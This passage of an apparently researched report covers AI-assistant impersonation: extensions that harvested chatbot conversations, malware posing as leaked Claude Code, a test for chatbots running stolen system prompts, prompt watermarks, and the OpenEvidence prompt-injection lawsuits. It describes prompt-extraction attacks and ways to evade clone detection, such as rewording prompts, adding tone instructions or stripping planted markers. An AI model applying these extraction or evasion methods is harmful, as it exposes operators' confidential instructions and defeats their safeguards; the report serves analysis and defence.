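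The larger copy returned to the Chrome Web Store under a new name, *Smart Sidebar*. Its page shows 400,000 users and, again, a "Featured" badge. G DATA reported in June 2026 that Smart Sidebar stole conversations, but its analysts had examined version 1.9.6, which OX Security also examined in December. It is therefore unclear whether the relisted versions still stole conversations.

### Why a working copy deceives better than an empty fake

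These copies took conversations as people had them, so they collected more the longer they stayed in the browser. A useful chat sidebar gave people a reason to keep them. If the sidebar had done nothing, users would quickly have become suspicious, deleted the extension and left bad reviews, and the publisher would have collected almost nothing.

The sidebar also earned the copies good reviews, and the smaller copy had a rating of 4.6 stars before its removal. Many of those ratings may have been genuine, because the sidebar worked and reviewers couldn't see the uploads.

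The sidebar also gave the extensions a plausible reason to request the permission that made the theft possible. An assistant that helps with any web page needs to read any web page, so a user who knew what the product did would expect the request. The same request would have been harder to justify for an extension that only changed the browser's colours.

Nothing looked wrong on ChatGPT's website either. The user was talking to the real ChatGPT, which gave its usual answers while the extension copied them. Checking the web address would not have revealed the copying, because the address was the right one.

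Uninstalling one copy opened the other's store page in a new tab, apparently to win back the user. Mishcon de Reya's *Malicious Chrome extensions harvest AI conversations from 900K users* (2026) cautions that this may not have happened on every installation. Microsoft also found that some browsers with built-in AI agents downloaded the extensions without the user's explicit approval.

### Who was harmed, and how many

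The two extensions had about 900,000 users in total, compared with about a million for the genuine one. AITOPIA may have lost customers, and it could easily have been blamed because both copies referred to it in their privacy policies. But the copies directly harmed the people who installed them and others whose information those users handled.

Suppose an employee of the pharmacy chain installs the sidebar to help her write emails. She pastes a complaint containing a customer's name and prescription into ChatGPT and asks for a polite reply. Half an hour later, those details are on a stranger's server, even though the customer never installed anything. The sidebar also sends the addresses of the employee's other tabs, which can contain search terms, the names of internal company systems, and the session tokens that keep a user logged in. A thief with a valid token may be able to enter an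 account without its password.

Google removed the extensions, but nobody can take back the conversations they had already sent to the publisher's server. AITOPIA, by contrast, can win back customers it lost.

Reports variously describe the 900,000 figure as users, downloads or installs, but it is not a count of victims. SecurityWeek writes only that as many people were "potentially" affected. Some users will have declined the consent request, at least until the next update. Others may not have used ChatGPT or DeepSeek in that browser, although the extension could still record the pages they visited. Anyone who installed both copies counts twice. However, if the store's figures cover only current users, they leave out people who had already uninstalled a copy.

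Microsoft detected the extensions' activity in more than 20,000 enterprise tenants, the separate accounts that organisations hold with its services. This is the best independent evidence that the extensions were widely used, but it doesn't show how many conversations the publisher obtained from those tenants. OX Security says the data could be used for corporate espionage, identity theft and targeted phishing, but doesn't document a case of such use.

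### Copying without a system prompt

Neither copy depended on extracting a system prompt, so protecting AITOPIA's prompts would not have stopped them. An extension's code is on the computer of everyone who installs it, where a copier can read and change it. If the publisher used AITOPIA's white-label kit, he didn't even have to do that. People installed the sidebar to use well-known models such as GPT-5 and Claude, and a copier can rent access to those.

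Other extensions have impersonated chatbots without copying a product's code. Paubox's *Fake AI browser extensions steal data from over 260K Chrome users* describes 30 nearly identical extensions, some of which posed as Gemini or ChatGPT. They displayed a chat page from the operator's server on top of the browser page. The server received whatever the user typed and may have passed it to a real language model, which would explain the convincing answers. In PYMNTS's *Fraudulent AI Assistants Target User Information*, a Google spokesperson said the company had removed all of the extensions.

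Browser extensions can steal AI conversations without imitating a chatbot. Urban VPN, a private browsing extension with a 4.7-star rating, collected chats from eight AI services, and G DATA found that it did so even when the VPN was off. Similarweb, which sells web traffic data, also collects AI conversations through its extension, but according to The Hacker News, it discloses in its privacy policy that it collects users' prompts, uploaded files and the answers they receive.

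So an impersonator needs a name and appearance that people trust, and answers good enough that they keep using it. For a general assistant, any capable model can supply the answers. An extracted prompt is more useful when users know how the original behaves. A regular customer of the pharmacy might notice that a fake Fern doesn't send questions about children's doses to a pharmacist, as the real one does, but a first-time visitor would have nothing to compare it with.

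It is hard to estimate from cases like these how many impersonators use extracted prompts. Security companies caught these extensions because of the data the extensions sent from users' computers. The same methods could easily miss a clone that runs a stolen prompt on its own website, which may send nothing unusual because users type everything into it voluntarily.

### The Claude Code leak and the fake downloads

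In spring 2026, the source code of a popular AI product became accessible to the public, but criminals made little use of it to impersonate the product. On March 31, Anthropic released version 2.1.88 of Claude Code, its programming assistant, through npm, a public service from which programmers install software. The package included a source map, a file that links a finished program to its original code to help programmers find faults. Anyone with the file could access about 512,000 lines of source code in roughly 1,900 files.

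Anthropic confirmed the leak. A spokesperson called it "a release packaging issue caused by human error, not a security breach" and said it had exposed no sensitive customer data or credentials (Nolan 2026, *Anthropic mistakenly leaks its own AI coding tool’s source code*). The cause resembles that of the Gemini leak. According to Trend Micro's *Weaponizing Trust Signals*, the tool that assembled the program created source maps by default, and the project's settings did not exclude them from the release.

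The leak contained much more than prompt extraction usually yields. Zscaler, another security company, lists among the exposed parts system prompts, the code that handles tool calls and permissions, and more than 20 unreleased features. It lists no model weights. Trend Micro also found an anti-distillation measure that adds false tool definitions to spoil the data of competitors who train on Claude Code's traffic. Anthropic sent copyright notices to some of the sites hosting copies, but the code had already spread to hundreds of public repositories on code-sharing sites such as GitHub.

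The leaked code was useful to anyone who wanted to build a rival programming assistant, but within a day criminals were using the leak to spread malware. Zscaler found a GitHub repository that claimed to offer a working version of the code, with business features unlocked and no message limits. It appeared near the top of Google's results for "leaked Claude Code". The download installed Vidar, which steals passwords and other data, and GhostSocks, which lets criminals route their internet traffic through the victim's computer.

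Trend Micro found 104 repositories with related keywords created in the week after the leak, and confirmed that two of them distributed the malware. Most of the repositories may have been harmless. The criminals had probably been running the same campaign since February, using the names of more than 25 products, including a voice changer and a YouTube downloader. The malicious program worked the same way under every name, so it can't have been a modified Claude Code. According to Trend Micro, the attackers were exploiting the hype and didn't need the source code.

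These fakes contained no working programming assistant and didn't need one. Vidar takes saved passwords as soon as the victim runs the program, so it hardly matters if he deletes it a minute later. The AITOPIA copies needed a working sidebar because their publisher had to keep users for weeks to collect their conversations.

Later fakes didn't need a leak either. Underhill (2026), in *Fake Claude Code Installers Deliver Credential-Stealing Malware*, reports that by June researchers had found dozens of websites posing as Claude Code and other developer platforms. Programmers who came for installation instructions got commands that stole their passwords, access keys and cryptocurrency.

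## A test for whether a chatbot runs a stolen prompt

The owner of a chatbot usually can't read a suspected clone's system prompt, but she can chat with the clone. Chen, Gao and colleagues propose a test that requires only this, called Black-Box Behavioral Fingerprinting (BBF), in *Do System Prompts Leave Behavioral Fingerprints?* (August 2026). BBF recognises many clones, including ones with reworded prompts. But they didn't test it on honest competitors with the same function, and it would probably flag many of those too.

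### How the test works

Suppose the pharmacy suspects that a bot on another website runs Fern's prompt.

1. The pharmacy picks a set of ordinary questions and asks Fern each one three times.
2. An embedding model turns each answer into a vector, and the pharmacy averages the three vectors for each question to even out random variation. These averages are Fern's fingerprint.
3. The pharmacy writes an unrelated prompt, one for a different task in the same field, such as drafting newsletters for pharmacies. It asks a bot with this prompt the same questions and averages the answers in the same way.
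4. It does the same with the suspect.
5. For each question, it calculates whether the suspect's answers are closer to Fern's than the newsletter bot's are.

The newsletter bot is there because any two bots will give similar answers to a factual question, whatever their prompts. For question *k*, the test subtracts this ordinary similarity:

gapₖ = cos(original, suspect) − cos(original, unrelated).

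The test classifies the suspect as a clone if the gap is positive for more than half of the questions. Chen and colleagues found that 25 questions were enough, so the pharmacy would have to send the suspect only 75 messages.

### The majority vote

If a clone produces a positive gap on each question with probability *p* > ½, and the questions are independent, a vote over *T* questions detects the clone with a probability of at least

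1 − exp(−2*T*(*p* − ½)²).

In the experiments, 78.6% of the gaps for clones were positive. With *T* = 25 and *p* = 0.786, the exponent is −2 × 25 × 0.286², or about −4.09. Since e^−4.09 is about 0.017, the vote should detect at least 98.3% of clones. The exact binomial calculation gives more than 99.9%.

Real questions aren't fully independent. If a bot's answer to one question is too short to show its style, its answers to the other 24 probably are too. The 78.6% is also an average over easy and hard cases. If *p* were 0.95 for half of the clones and 0.622 for the rest, the average would be the same, but the bound would guarantee only about 52% detection for the harder half. Where *p* is below ½, asking more questions makes a wrong verdict more likely.

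### Results on four model families

Chen and colleagues used Claude Haiku 4.5, GPT-4o mini, DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen-Plus, and 250 questions from each of eight public benchmarks covering general knowledge, trivia, sentiment, logical inference, medicine, contracts, maths and news summaries. For each benchmark they wrote an original prompt, a clone that gave the same instructions in other words, and an unrelated prompt. They tried every combination of the original's model and the suspect's model, which made 128 scenarios and 288,000 responses.

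They report the results as AUC, the area under a curve that plots correct detections against false alarms as the threshold changes. Here, AUC is roughly the chance that a clone scores higher than the unrelated bot when one question is drawn at random for each. A perfect test has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5. An AUC below 0.5 means the clone tends to look less like the original than the unrelated bot does. Each score is for a single question, so an AUC of 0.876 doesn't mean the test classifies 87.6% of chatbots correctly.

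| Original runs on | Suspect on Claude | Suspect on GPT | Suspect on DeepSeek | Suspect on Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude | 0.967 | 0.693 | 0.688 | 0.619 |
| GPT | 0.830 | 0.875 | 0.719 | 0.736 |
| DeepSeek | 0.863 | 0.782 | 0.867 | 0.640 |
| Qwen | 0.843 | 0.649 | 0.636 | 0.796 |

The average was 0.876 when both bots used the same model and 0.725 when they used different ones. Clones were easiest to recognise on Claude and hardest on Qwen. A medical prompt moved from any of the other three models to Qwen scored between 0.529 and 0.539, so a copier could have escaped detection by switching to Qwen.

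The test failed outright, with an AUC of 0.50 or less, in 11 of the 128 scenarios:

- Five failures involved contracts. The software had loaded the wrong data without warning, so prompts for analysing contracts received reading-comprehension passages. Chen and colleagues reasonably leave these out when they judge the method, which reduces the count to 6 failures in 112 scenarios.
- Three involved sentiment, where answers were often shorter than 50 tokens. A prompt moved from Claude to GPT scored only 0.239.
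- Three involved news summaries and particular pairs of models whose styles didn't match.

A threshold of 0.50 is lenient. Without the contracts, another 12 scenarios scored between 0.50 and 0.60, which is hardly better than guessing.

Selecting the questions improved the test. Chen and colleagues ranked them by how much the original bot's answers differed from the unrelated bot's, and kept those with the largest differences. On held-out general-knowledge questions, this raised the AUC from 0.878 to 0.980. The average gain in AUC was 0.120 across models and 0.045 on the same model.

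An owner may also need to know which model the suspect uses. Chen and colleagues write that she doesn't need to, and their published procedure runs the unrelated prompt on the original's model. But they explain some of their results by differences between unrelated prompts on different models, which suggests that in their experiments they ran it on the suspect's model. The owner could try to identify the model first. In *Black-Box Forensics for Conversational LLM Agents*, White, Jafari and Berg-Kirkpatrick (2026) did this with 98% accuracy from a few turns of ordinary conversation, though they were choosing among only six known models.

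### Rewording the prompt and changing its tone

A copier can easily have a language model reword the stolen prompt. Chen and colleagues had GPT-4o mini do this at three levels, from replacing words with synonyms to rewriting the whole prompt while keeping its function. They tested the reworded prompts on six benchmarks, with Claude as the model for both bots. Even after a complete rewrite, the test's AUC was at least 0.889.

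The test also detected a clone that imitated a noisy extraction. On general knowledge, that clone scored 0.982, while one that the researchers had paraphrased by hand scored 0.886. The researchers suspect that extracted text keeps more of the original's phrasing, while a person who rewrites a prompt adds their own style.

Changing the tone of the answers worked much better for the copier. When Chen and colleagues put one sentence asking for a formal academic tone in front of the cloned prompt, the AUC fell from 0.978 to 0.547 on logical inference but hardly changed on general knowledge (0.855 before, 0.863 after). The inference answers are short and follow a fixed structure, so style makes up much of what the embedding model can compare. Chen and colleagues advise against using BBF on anyone who may know about it. They tried only a few such additions on two benchmarks, so others may work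 on longer answers.

### Why an honest competitor can look like a clone

These results all concern clones that the test misses. An owner who plans to accuse someone also needs to know how often the test flags a bot that doesn't run the stolen prompt, and the bound on the majority vote doesn't cover that.

Chen and colleagues print the three prompts for medicine in full. The original is for answering board-exam questions with key findings, possible diagnoses, reasoning and an answer. The clone has the same parts under slightly different headings. The unrelated prompt is for designing courses for medical students, with learning objectives, a case outline and a marking scheme. A bot with the unrelated prompt may well respond to an exam question with a lesson plan. Almost any bot that answers exam questions would be closer to the original than that, even if its developer had never seen the original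 prompt. Clinicians also usually think in the order of findings, diagnoses and reasoning, so an independent developer could easily choose the same format.

The pharmacy would have the same problem with a rival chain that built its own support bot. The similarities in this table are invented. The baseline in the last column is instead the average of several support bots that people wrote without seeing Fern's prompt.

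| Suspect | Similarity to Fern | Gap with newsletter bot as baseline (0.60) | Gap with independent support bots as baseline (0.82) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clone of Fern | 0.90 | +0.30 | +0.08 |
| Honest rival | 0.83 | +0.23 | +0.01 |

Both suspects have large positive gaps against the newsletter bot, so the vote would classify both as clones. Most of each gap arises because the suspect is a support bot. Only the second baseline removes the similarity that any support bot would have.

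The paraphrase results support the same conclusion. Chen and colleagues present the result of 0.889 after a complete rewrite as a strength, and it does help catch thieves, but a prompt that shares only its function with the original is also roughly what an independent competitor would write. Their finding that the choice of prompt explains 24.4% of the variation in the similarity of answers has a similar limitation. One of the three prompts they compared had a different task, so part of that variation must come from the task rather than from anything a copier could have stolen.

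The voting rule is a problem even when the suspect has a different function. Suppose the suspect's prompt and the unrelated prompt are both innocent and drawn at random from the same pool. Each is equally likely to be closer to Fern on most questions. With 25 questions, the vote can't tie unless a gap is exactly zero, so the test would flag an innocent suspect half the time. Selecting questions probably makes this worse, because the owner keeps those on which the unrelated bot differed most from the original, and another innocent bot will usually differ less on them. The main experiments couldn't reveal either problem because each benchmark had only one unrelated prompt and no second innocent bot to compare with it.

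Researchers who detect copied software measure both missed copies and false alarms. In *Detection of LLM-assisted Code Plagiarism Using k-gram Software Birthmarks*, Fedorov, Monden and colleagues (2026) had language models rewrite Java programs, then tried to recognise the copies from short sequences of low-level instructions. They define resilience as the share of copies a test recognises, and credibility as the share of independent programs it correctly clears. They combine the two in a harmonic mean, so a test that flags everything scores zero. BBF has figures for resilience but no useful figure for credibility.

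Fedorov and colleagues also made an easy comparison, because their independent programs came from unrelated projects. *Project-wise Comparison of Software Birthmarks Using Weighted Partial Similarity* (2026) warns that small or generic pieces of software can look alike even when developed independently. Short prompts for a common task, such as translation, would have the same problem.

Tests for stolen models have already wrongly flagged independent ones. *On the Robustness of Dataset Inference* (2022) proves that one well-known test can flag an independent model as stolen when it was trained on separate data of the same kind. *Holmes* (2025) reports that the same test misjudged all the independent vision models in its experiment.

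### What would separate copying from independent design

The missing control is a group of bots that do the same job but were written independently of Fern. The pharmacy could give 20 people a one-page description of a pharmacy support bot and have each write a system prompt without seeing Fern's. It would then run these prompts on the suspect's model, with similar documents, and measure how close each bot comes to Fern. If the suspect were another independent design, it would have a 1 in 21 chance, about 5%, of being the closest. If it is closer than all 20, the pharmacy has some evidence of copying. Using 100 such bots would reduce the chance to about 1%.

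This calculation assumes that the 20 writers resemble real competitors. They may not, since a real competitor might have started from the same published template as the pharmacy.

The pharmacy should also prefer questions on which Fern disagrees with the independent support bots. BBF favours questions on which Fern and the newsletter bot disagree, and these mostly reveal that Fern is a support bot. Most pharmacies would send a question about a child's dose to a pharmacist, so a matching answer would be little evidence of copying. Few would happen to pass refunds to staff at exactly £40, so questions about refunds of £39 and £41 would be more informative. The pharmacy should choose the questions, the independent bots and the threshold before contacting the suspect, so that it can't adjust them to get the answer it expects.

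White and colleagues provide some evidence that a program can tell apart bots with the same function. They trained a program on other data to judge whether two conversations came from the same bot, then tested it on 50 conversations with each of five public airline assistants. They removed the airlines' names and the opening message from these conversations and replaced destinations and flight details. The program still reached an AUC of 0.867, or 0.927 when it combined 50 comparisons. At the threshold they used for the combined result, it recognised 60% of the matching pairs and wrongly matched about 8.5% of the pairs from different airlines (calculated from their figures).

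This comparison is more relevant than one between a support bot and a newsletter writer, but it still doesn't test for clones, because none of the five assistants was a known copy of another. The airlines may also use different models and documents, so the program may have told the assistants apart by those rather than by their system prompts. When White and colleagues held the model constant and trained classifiers to distinguish a prompt from its paraphrase, accuracy fell below 80%. Independently written prompts that closely resemble each other could be just as hard to tell apart.

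Even a well-controlled match wouldn't prove that the rival took the text. He could have discovered the £40 limit by asking Fern for refunds, then written his own rule. *LiteGuard* (2026), which deals with copied models, recommends treating a match as preliminary evidence, not a verdict. Chen and colleagues also describe their results as statistical evidence, not legal conclusions, and advise using the test only where there is already reason for suspicion.

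### Markers planted in the prompt

An owner can avoid much of this difficulty by adding a marker to her prompt before anyone steals it. The marker is an instruction that should do nothing in normal use but makes the bot respond in an unusual way to a secret question. A competitor who wrote his own prompt has no reason to include it. *FIT-Print* (2025) makes a related argument that checking a model for a specific signature chosen in advance leaves less room for false claims than looking for general similarity.

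*PromptCARE* (2023) was an early scheme for marking prompts, but checking the marker required the probabilities that the model assigned to its next words, which most chatbots don't show. *PromptCOS* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2025) needed only the answers. It measured how closely any part of an answer matched the expected marker, on a scale from 0 to 1. Bots with a marked prompt averaged 0.99, and bots with unmarked prompts for the same task averaged 0.17. The unmarked prompts are the kind of control that BBF lacks. However, the largest model in the study had seven billion parameters, and adding the marker requires access to the model's weights, so the pharmacy couldn't use this method with its rented model.

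Huang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *SkillCODER*, published a method in November that works with rented models. They designed it for skills like those in ChatGPT's skills folder, which are usually longer than a system prompt. A language model spreads several readable conditional instructions across the document. If a question contains a cue derived from the owner's secret key, the agent adds a short block with five fixed fields to its answer. The owner sends each question once with the real cue and once with a decoy in the same format, then calculates

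score = (1/*n*) Σ (*v*ᵢ⁺ − λ*v*ᵢ⁻).

Here *n* is the number of question pairs, and *v*ᵢ⁺ and *v*ᵢ⁻ measure, on a scale from 0 to 1, how well the answers to the real cue and the decoy match the expected block. The weight λ, which is at least 1, penalises responses to the decoy. The test classifies the chatbot as a copy if the score exceeds a threshold τ that the owner fixed beforehand.

An innocent bot should respond to the real cue no more than to the decoy. If so, and if the pairs are independent, the chance of a false accusation is at most exp(−2*n*τ²/(1 + λ)²). With the 32 pairs that Huang and colleagues used, and with λ = 1 and τ = 0.5 chosen here only for illustration, this limit is e^−4, or about 1.8%. The bound for BBF instead limits missed clones.

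The test distinguished real cues from decoys 99.2% of the time across six models and three agent frameworks. In another experiment, independently written skills scored 0.000. Huang and colleagues also varied a few words in each buyer's copy, such as "ledger" in one and "registry" in another. With 16 buyers, they correctly identified whose copy had leaked 99.3% of the time. Tracing a leak to a buyer matters less to the pharmacy, which doesn't sell its prompt.

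Adding markers lowered the quality of the agents' answers by an average of 9.8 points out of 100 on open models and about 13 on the two commercial ones, and it made the main instruction file 74% larger. Rewriting a skill can also weaken its markers. After GPT-4o rewrote a whole skill, the test was still right 96.1% of the time. When the researchers gave another model a description of the method and told it to remove anything suspicious, accuracy fell to 87.9%, and the skill kept about 85% of its usefulness.

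An owner can't add a marker to copies of a prompt that have already leaked. A marker is also copied only when the prompt's text is copied. PRSA, the program that infers a prompt from example answers, would probably miss it because ordinary answers don't contain it. A marker also can't show who extracted the prompt, because the suspect bot would give the same telltale answer whether its operator extracted the prompt himself or found it in a public collection of leaks.

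## The OpenEvidence lawsuits and whether system prompts are secrets

Unlike a marker, an operator's chat records may show who tried to extract a prompt. In February 2025 OpenEvidence, a company in Cambridge, Massachusetts, that runs a chatbot for doctors, used such records to sue Pathway Medical, a competitor in Montreal. In June it brought similar suits against Doximity and Veracity Health. It accused its rivals of using its chatbot under false pretences to obtain confidential information, above all its system prompt. By October 2026 OpenEvidence had withdrawn one suit and settled the other two, so the accusations remain unproven.

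### What each side said had happened

OpenEvidence's *Complaint for Misappropriation of Trade Secrets* (2025) says that members of the public could ask the company's assistant two questions a week, while registered healthcare professionals could ask as many as they liked. To register, they had to give their National Provider Identifier (NPI), a ten-digit number that the US government assigns to healthcare providers.

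OpenEvidence alleges that Louis Mullie, Pathway's co-founder and chief medical officer, registered in September 2024 using the NPI of a real medical professional in Florida. On November 9 he allegedly sent the assistant dozens of prompt injections, some openly asking for the system prompt. OpenEvidence demanded in December that Pathway stop, and alleges that Pathway accessed the assistant once more afterward.

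Pathway replied with a motion to dismiss, which asks the judge to end a case before either side has to produce evidence. At that stage the judge assumes the plaintiff's factual allegations are true and considers only whether they would support a plausible claim. Pathway Medical's *Memorandum of Law in Support of Motion to Dismiss* (2025) describes the questioning as a single 15-minute chat. Pathway adds that Mullie is a licensed doctor in Canada and so has no NPI, and that he otherwise used his real name and email address. Pathway also alleges that OpenEvidence's technical lead of engineering, who is not a physician, registered with Pathway as one.

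The most important disagreement is over whether the assistant disclosed anything. OpenEvidence quotes eight of the questions but none of the answers. Pathway says the answers were all versions of a statement that the question was outside the assistant's scope. OpenEvidence alleges only "on information and belief" that Pathway obtained all or part of the prompt and used it. Lawyers use that phrase for things their client believes but can't yet show from direct knowledge.

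OpenEvidence ran the assistant, so it presumably had the answers, and its lawyers would have had a strong reason to mention any that contained the prompt. This makes it doubtful that the November chat leaked much, but it doesn't rule out a leak through other accounts, which OpenEvidence suspected Pathway of opening under false names.

### Whether there was a secret and whether anyone took it

The central claim was under the Defend Trade Secrets Act, a federal law. Information counts as a trade secret under the Act if it meets two conditions:

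- The owner has taken reasonable measures to keep it secret.
- It has economic value because other people don't generally know it and can't readily ascertain it through proper means.

The owner must also show misappropriation, which means that somebody knowingly acquired the secret by improper means, or disclosed or used it without consent.

Pathway's first objection was that OpenEvidence had never identified its secret. OpenEvidence called the system prompt a "blueprint" and a "crown jewel" but did not show it to the court, even under seal, where the public could not see it. Pathway cited earlier decisions that require a description that a lay person can understand and that separates what the law can protect from what it can't.

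The demand is reasonable, because large parts of most system prompts are commonplace. If the pharmacy sued a rival over Fern's prompt, it could hardly claim to own the instruction to answer politely. It would have to identify something more specific, such as a tested procedure for working out which medicine a confused customer means. OpenEvidence could have been that specific in a sealed filing.

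A precise description of the secret would also have limited what Pathway had to hand over. OpenEvidence asked the court to order Pathway to deliver all versions of its source code, along with internal messages. OpenEvidence did need to see some of the inside of Pathway's product, since even a good behavioural test can't prove that a rival copied a text. But until the secret is described, nobody can tell which parts of the rival's code are relevant. Pathway described the request as an attempt to take over a competitor's technology.

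Pathway's second objection was that OpenEvidence had alleged only attempts to acquire a secret, and that the Act doesn't cover attempts. But OpenEvidence had pleaded "actual or threatened" misappropriation, and the Act does let a judge forbid threatened misappropriation. So an unsuccessful attempt might have justified an order to stay away from the assistant, but it's hard to see how it could have justified damages for a stolen prompt.

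The two sides would also have had to argue about what the prompt was worth. OpenEvidence wrote that it had refined the prompt over years. Its lead counsel, Stephen Broome, treated the prompt as software. *Health Tech Startup Alleges Doximity Used Prompt Injection* quotes him as saying it is well established that "underlying computer code is protectable". But in Bloomberg Law's *Trade Secrets Law Is Awkward Fit in AI Prompt-Hacking Lawsuit* (2025), James Grimmelmann, a law professor at Cornell, called system prompts "a really thin layer of instructions to customize an existing model" and thought the claims about damage were exaggerated.

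It probably matters little whether a prompt is code, because trade secret law can protect a recipe as well as a program. A prompt's value is harder to judge without seeing the text. OpenEvidence's own account of its advantages gives some support to Grimmelmann, since the company emphasises its access to medical research as it is published and its partnership with the *New England Journal of Medicine*, neither of which a competitor would get by obtaining the prompt.

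### Reasonable measures

OpenEvidence listed the steps it had taken to keep the prompt secret. Employees and consultants signed confidentiality agreements, and only the few employees who worked on the prompt could see it. The company encrypted code, banned suspicious accounts, prohibited extraction in its terms of use, and trained the model to resist prompt injection.

The internal steps are what a court would expect from any company with a trade secret. But OpenEvidence also gave its system prompt to a model that answers questions from strangers. Researchers had obtained the prompts of more than nine in ten custom GPTs with plain requests, and OWASP advises developers not to treat a system prompt as a secret. A defendant could use both facts to argue that a company that puts valuable text in a prompt isn't protecting it.

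Camilla Hrdy, a law professor at Rutgers, applied similar reasoning to contract terms. She told Bloomberg Law that if a company forbids reverse engineering but releases its AI to the public, the information is "still easy to ascertain" and shouldn't really be a trade secret.

But the Act requires only that measures be reasonable, not that they succeed. No known defence stops every extraction, and those that come closest make the chatbot worse at its job. A company that uses the best defences that leave its product usable has arguably met that standard. Eric Goldman of Santa Clara University expects that a court will eventually decide that "the model-maker did enough", even if clever people can still get around its defences. On this view, the main question is whether this operator did noticeably less than it could have, for example by relying on one defensive instruction and never testing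 it. How easy it is to extract instructions from chatbots in general matters little.

Pathway's version of events helps OpenEvidence here. If the assistant refused every request, the protective measures worked, at least in that chat. If it recited the prompt at once, OpenEvidence could easily prove that Pathway had acquired the text but would have more trouble proving that the text had been protected. A plaintiff in this position has the strongest case if the extraction succeeded but took a lot of effort.

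### Improper means

The Act's definition of "improper means" includes theft and misrepresentation but excludes reverse engineering, which is studying a product to find out how it works. For example, a company may buy a rival's blender, take it apart, and use whatever it learns about the motor.

Grimmelmann regards prompt extraction as "a widely practiced form of AI reverse engineering". Reverse engineering would be a strong defence for someone who had used a chatbot honestly. Perko, in *Defending the Algorithm™*, says Pathway made this argument in its motion to dismiss, but the motion doesn't contain it. Pathway argued that it had obtained nothing, and that companies in the field commonly open accounts with their competitors to compare products.

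OpenEvidence accepts that such comparison, called benchmarking, is legitimate. It likens benchmarking to tasting a rival's soda, and prompt injection to sneaking onto the rival's premises to get the recipe. The second analogy assumes what OpenEvidence had to prove, that Mullie's questions got him somewhere he had no right to be. He typed them into the same box that users type medical questions into. A closer analogy may be asking a shop assistant for the recipe, and if the assistant hands it over, people will disagree about who is at fault.

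This question also depends on how easy extraction is. The easier it is, the more it resembles looking at a product on public display. A company whose chatbot recites its prompt to anyone who asks may also fail the Act's second condition, because competitors can readily ascertain the text. When extraction takes persistent trickery, the prompt is better hidden and the extraction looks less like ordinary use.

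The answer can change as technology does. Goldman mentions a 1970 case in which a federal appeals court found that hiring a photographer to take pictures of a construction site from the air might be improper. Aerial photography was expensive then, so a builder could reasonably expect not to face it. Today anyone can look at satellite images for free. Prompt extraction may also be becoming so easy that companies can't reasonably expect to avoid it, now that agents such as JustAsk can choose and word the questions themselves.

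OpenEvidence's best evidence of improper means was therefore the alleged use of somebody else's NPI, which would be a misrepresentation regardless of what Mullie asked afterwards. Lawyers told Bloomberg Law that stolen credentials might satisfy this part of the claim, but that judges and juries might doubt that asking an AI for its secrets is improper by itself. Fabio Marino, a lawyer at Womble Bond Dickinson, said that someone who had legitimate access and only asked the right questions could argue that they hadn't misappropriated anything.

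Even the false credentials might have mattered less if the free public version used the same system prompt, because anyone could then have asked for the prompt without registering, though only two questions at a time. OpenEvidence wrote that the public version's model was trained on a smaller dataset, but did not say whether its prompt was different.

The pharmacy would have a weaker case than OpenEvidence because anyone who visits the website can use Fern. A rival's manager could extract Fern's prompt without pretending to be someone else.

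### Computer fraud

OpenEvidence also sued under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which forbids people to obtain information by accessing a computer without authorization or beyond what they are authorized to do. Pathway gave three reasons why the Act didn't apply.

First, it argued that the assistant was on a public website. It relied on *hiQ Labs v. LinkedIn*, a 2022 decision in which a federal appeals court noted that the public parts of a website have no limits on access. The decision fits the free version of OpenEvidence's assistant better than the unlimited version, which required registration. A judge in Massachusetts also doesn't have to follow the decision, because it came from the appeals court for the western states.

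Pathway next argued that it had obtained nothing proprietary. This point matters less here than for the trade secrets claim, because the Act refers to information in general. A judge might have decided that ordinary medical answers were enough if Mullie had no right to them.

Finally, Pathway argued that it had done no damage of the kind the Act covers. OpenEvidence claimed well over $5,000 for investigating and blocking accounts. Pathway quoted *Van Buren v. United States* (2021), in which the Supreme Court said that the Act's definitions of damage and loss focus on technological harms such as corrupted files. This is probably the strongest of the three replies, because a chatbot that discloses its prompt keeps working as before.

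The outcome mattered beyond these two companies because the same Act carries criminal penalties, which is also why courts tend to interpret it narrowly. Yang and colleagues, Wei and Xue, and others sent extraction requests to thousands of live chatbots. If a court had ruled that such a request is itself unauthorized access, these researchers might have risked prosecution. A ruling based only on the borrowed NPI would not have affected researchers who used their own accounts.

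### Terms of use and circumvention

The contract claim was simpler. OpenEvidence alleged that Mullie accepted its terms of use when he registered. The clauses it quotes prohibit users from impersonating anyone, circumventing protective technology, and searching the service with automated tools. None mentions prompt injection, though the one about protective technology may cover it. Impersonation is the clearest breach, if the allegation about the NPI is true.

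Pathway replied that the terms bound nobody, because visitors could use the site without clicking to accept them. That argument covers unregistered visitors, but Mullie had registered, so whether the terms bound him depends on what the registration page showed him. Pathway's better argument was that Massachusetts law requires harm, and that an account with an inaccurate number and a conversation "that went nowhere" had caused none. OpenEvidence might therefore have proved a breach and recovered very little.

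A contract also binds only those who agreed to it. Someone who finds the prompt in a public collection of leaks has made no promise to OpenEvidence.

Another claim relied on the Digital Millennium Copyright Act, which forbids bypassing technology that controls access to copyrighted works. OpenEvidence said this technology included its NPI requirement, passwords, blocked accounts and the assistant's built-in refusals. Pathway cited a 2024 decision from the same district that entering a valid username and password without permission does not count as bypassing such technology.

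On the refusals, Pathway cited a 2024 US Copyright Office report, which it summarised as concluding that adversarial prompts don't count as circumvention because they are technologically indistinguishable from ordinary ones. The Copyright Office was considering researchers, not competitors, but that reasoning doesn't depend on who writes the prompt.

It also fits how defensive instructions work, since they are only text and not a barrier. A filter that blocks copies of the prompt in the chatbot's answers is more like a lock. Someone who gets around it, as Zhang and colleagues did with Bing Chat by switching languages, might be easier to accuse of circumvention.

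The fifth claim, for unfair competition under Massachusetts law, depended largely on the trade secrets claim. It also required that the unfair conduct happened mainly in Massachusetts, but Pathway worked from Montreal.

### How the three suits ended

| Defendant | Suit filed | Federal court | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pathway Medical | February 2025 | Massachusetts | OpenEvidence withdrew it in October 2025 |
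| Veracity Health | June 2025 | Northern California | Settlement announced in October 2025 |
| Doximity | June 2025 | Massachusetts | Settlement reported in October 2026 |

OpenEvidence filed a new version of its complaint against Pathway on August 21, 2025. According to Perko, it now alleged an "elaborate conspiracy to steal proprietary AI technology". That month, Doximity, which runs an online platform for doctors, announced it was buying Pathway. Bloomberg Law's *OpenEvidence Drops Pathway Trade-Secrets Suit After Acquisition* (2025) reports that OpenEvidence then withdrew the suit without prejudice, meaning it could sue again, and planned to pursue the same allegations against Doximity. Chambers' *Trade Secrets 2026* (2026), a guide for lawyers, calls the suit perhaps the most closely watched of the recent Massachusetts trade secret cases.

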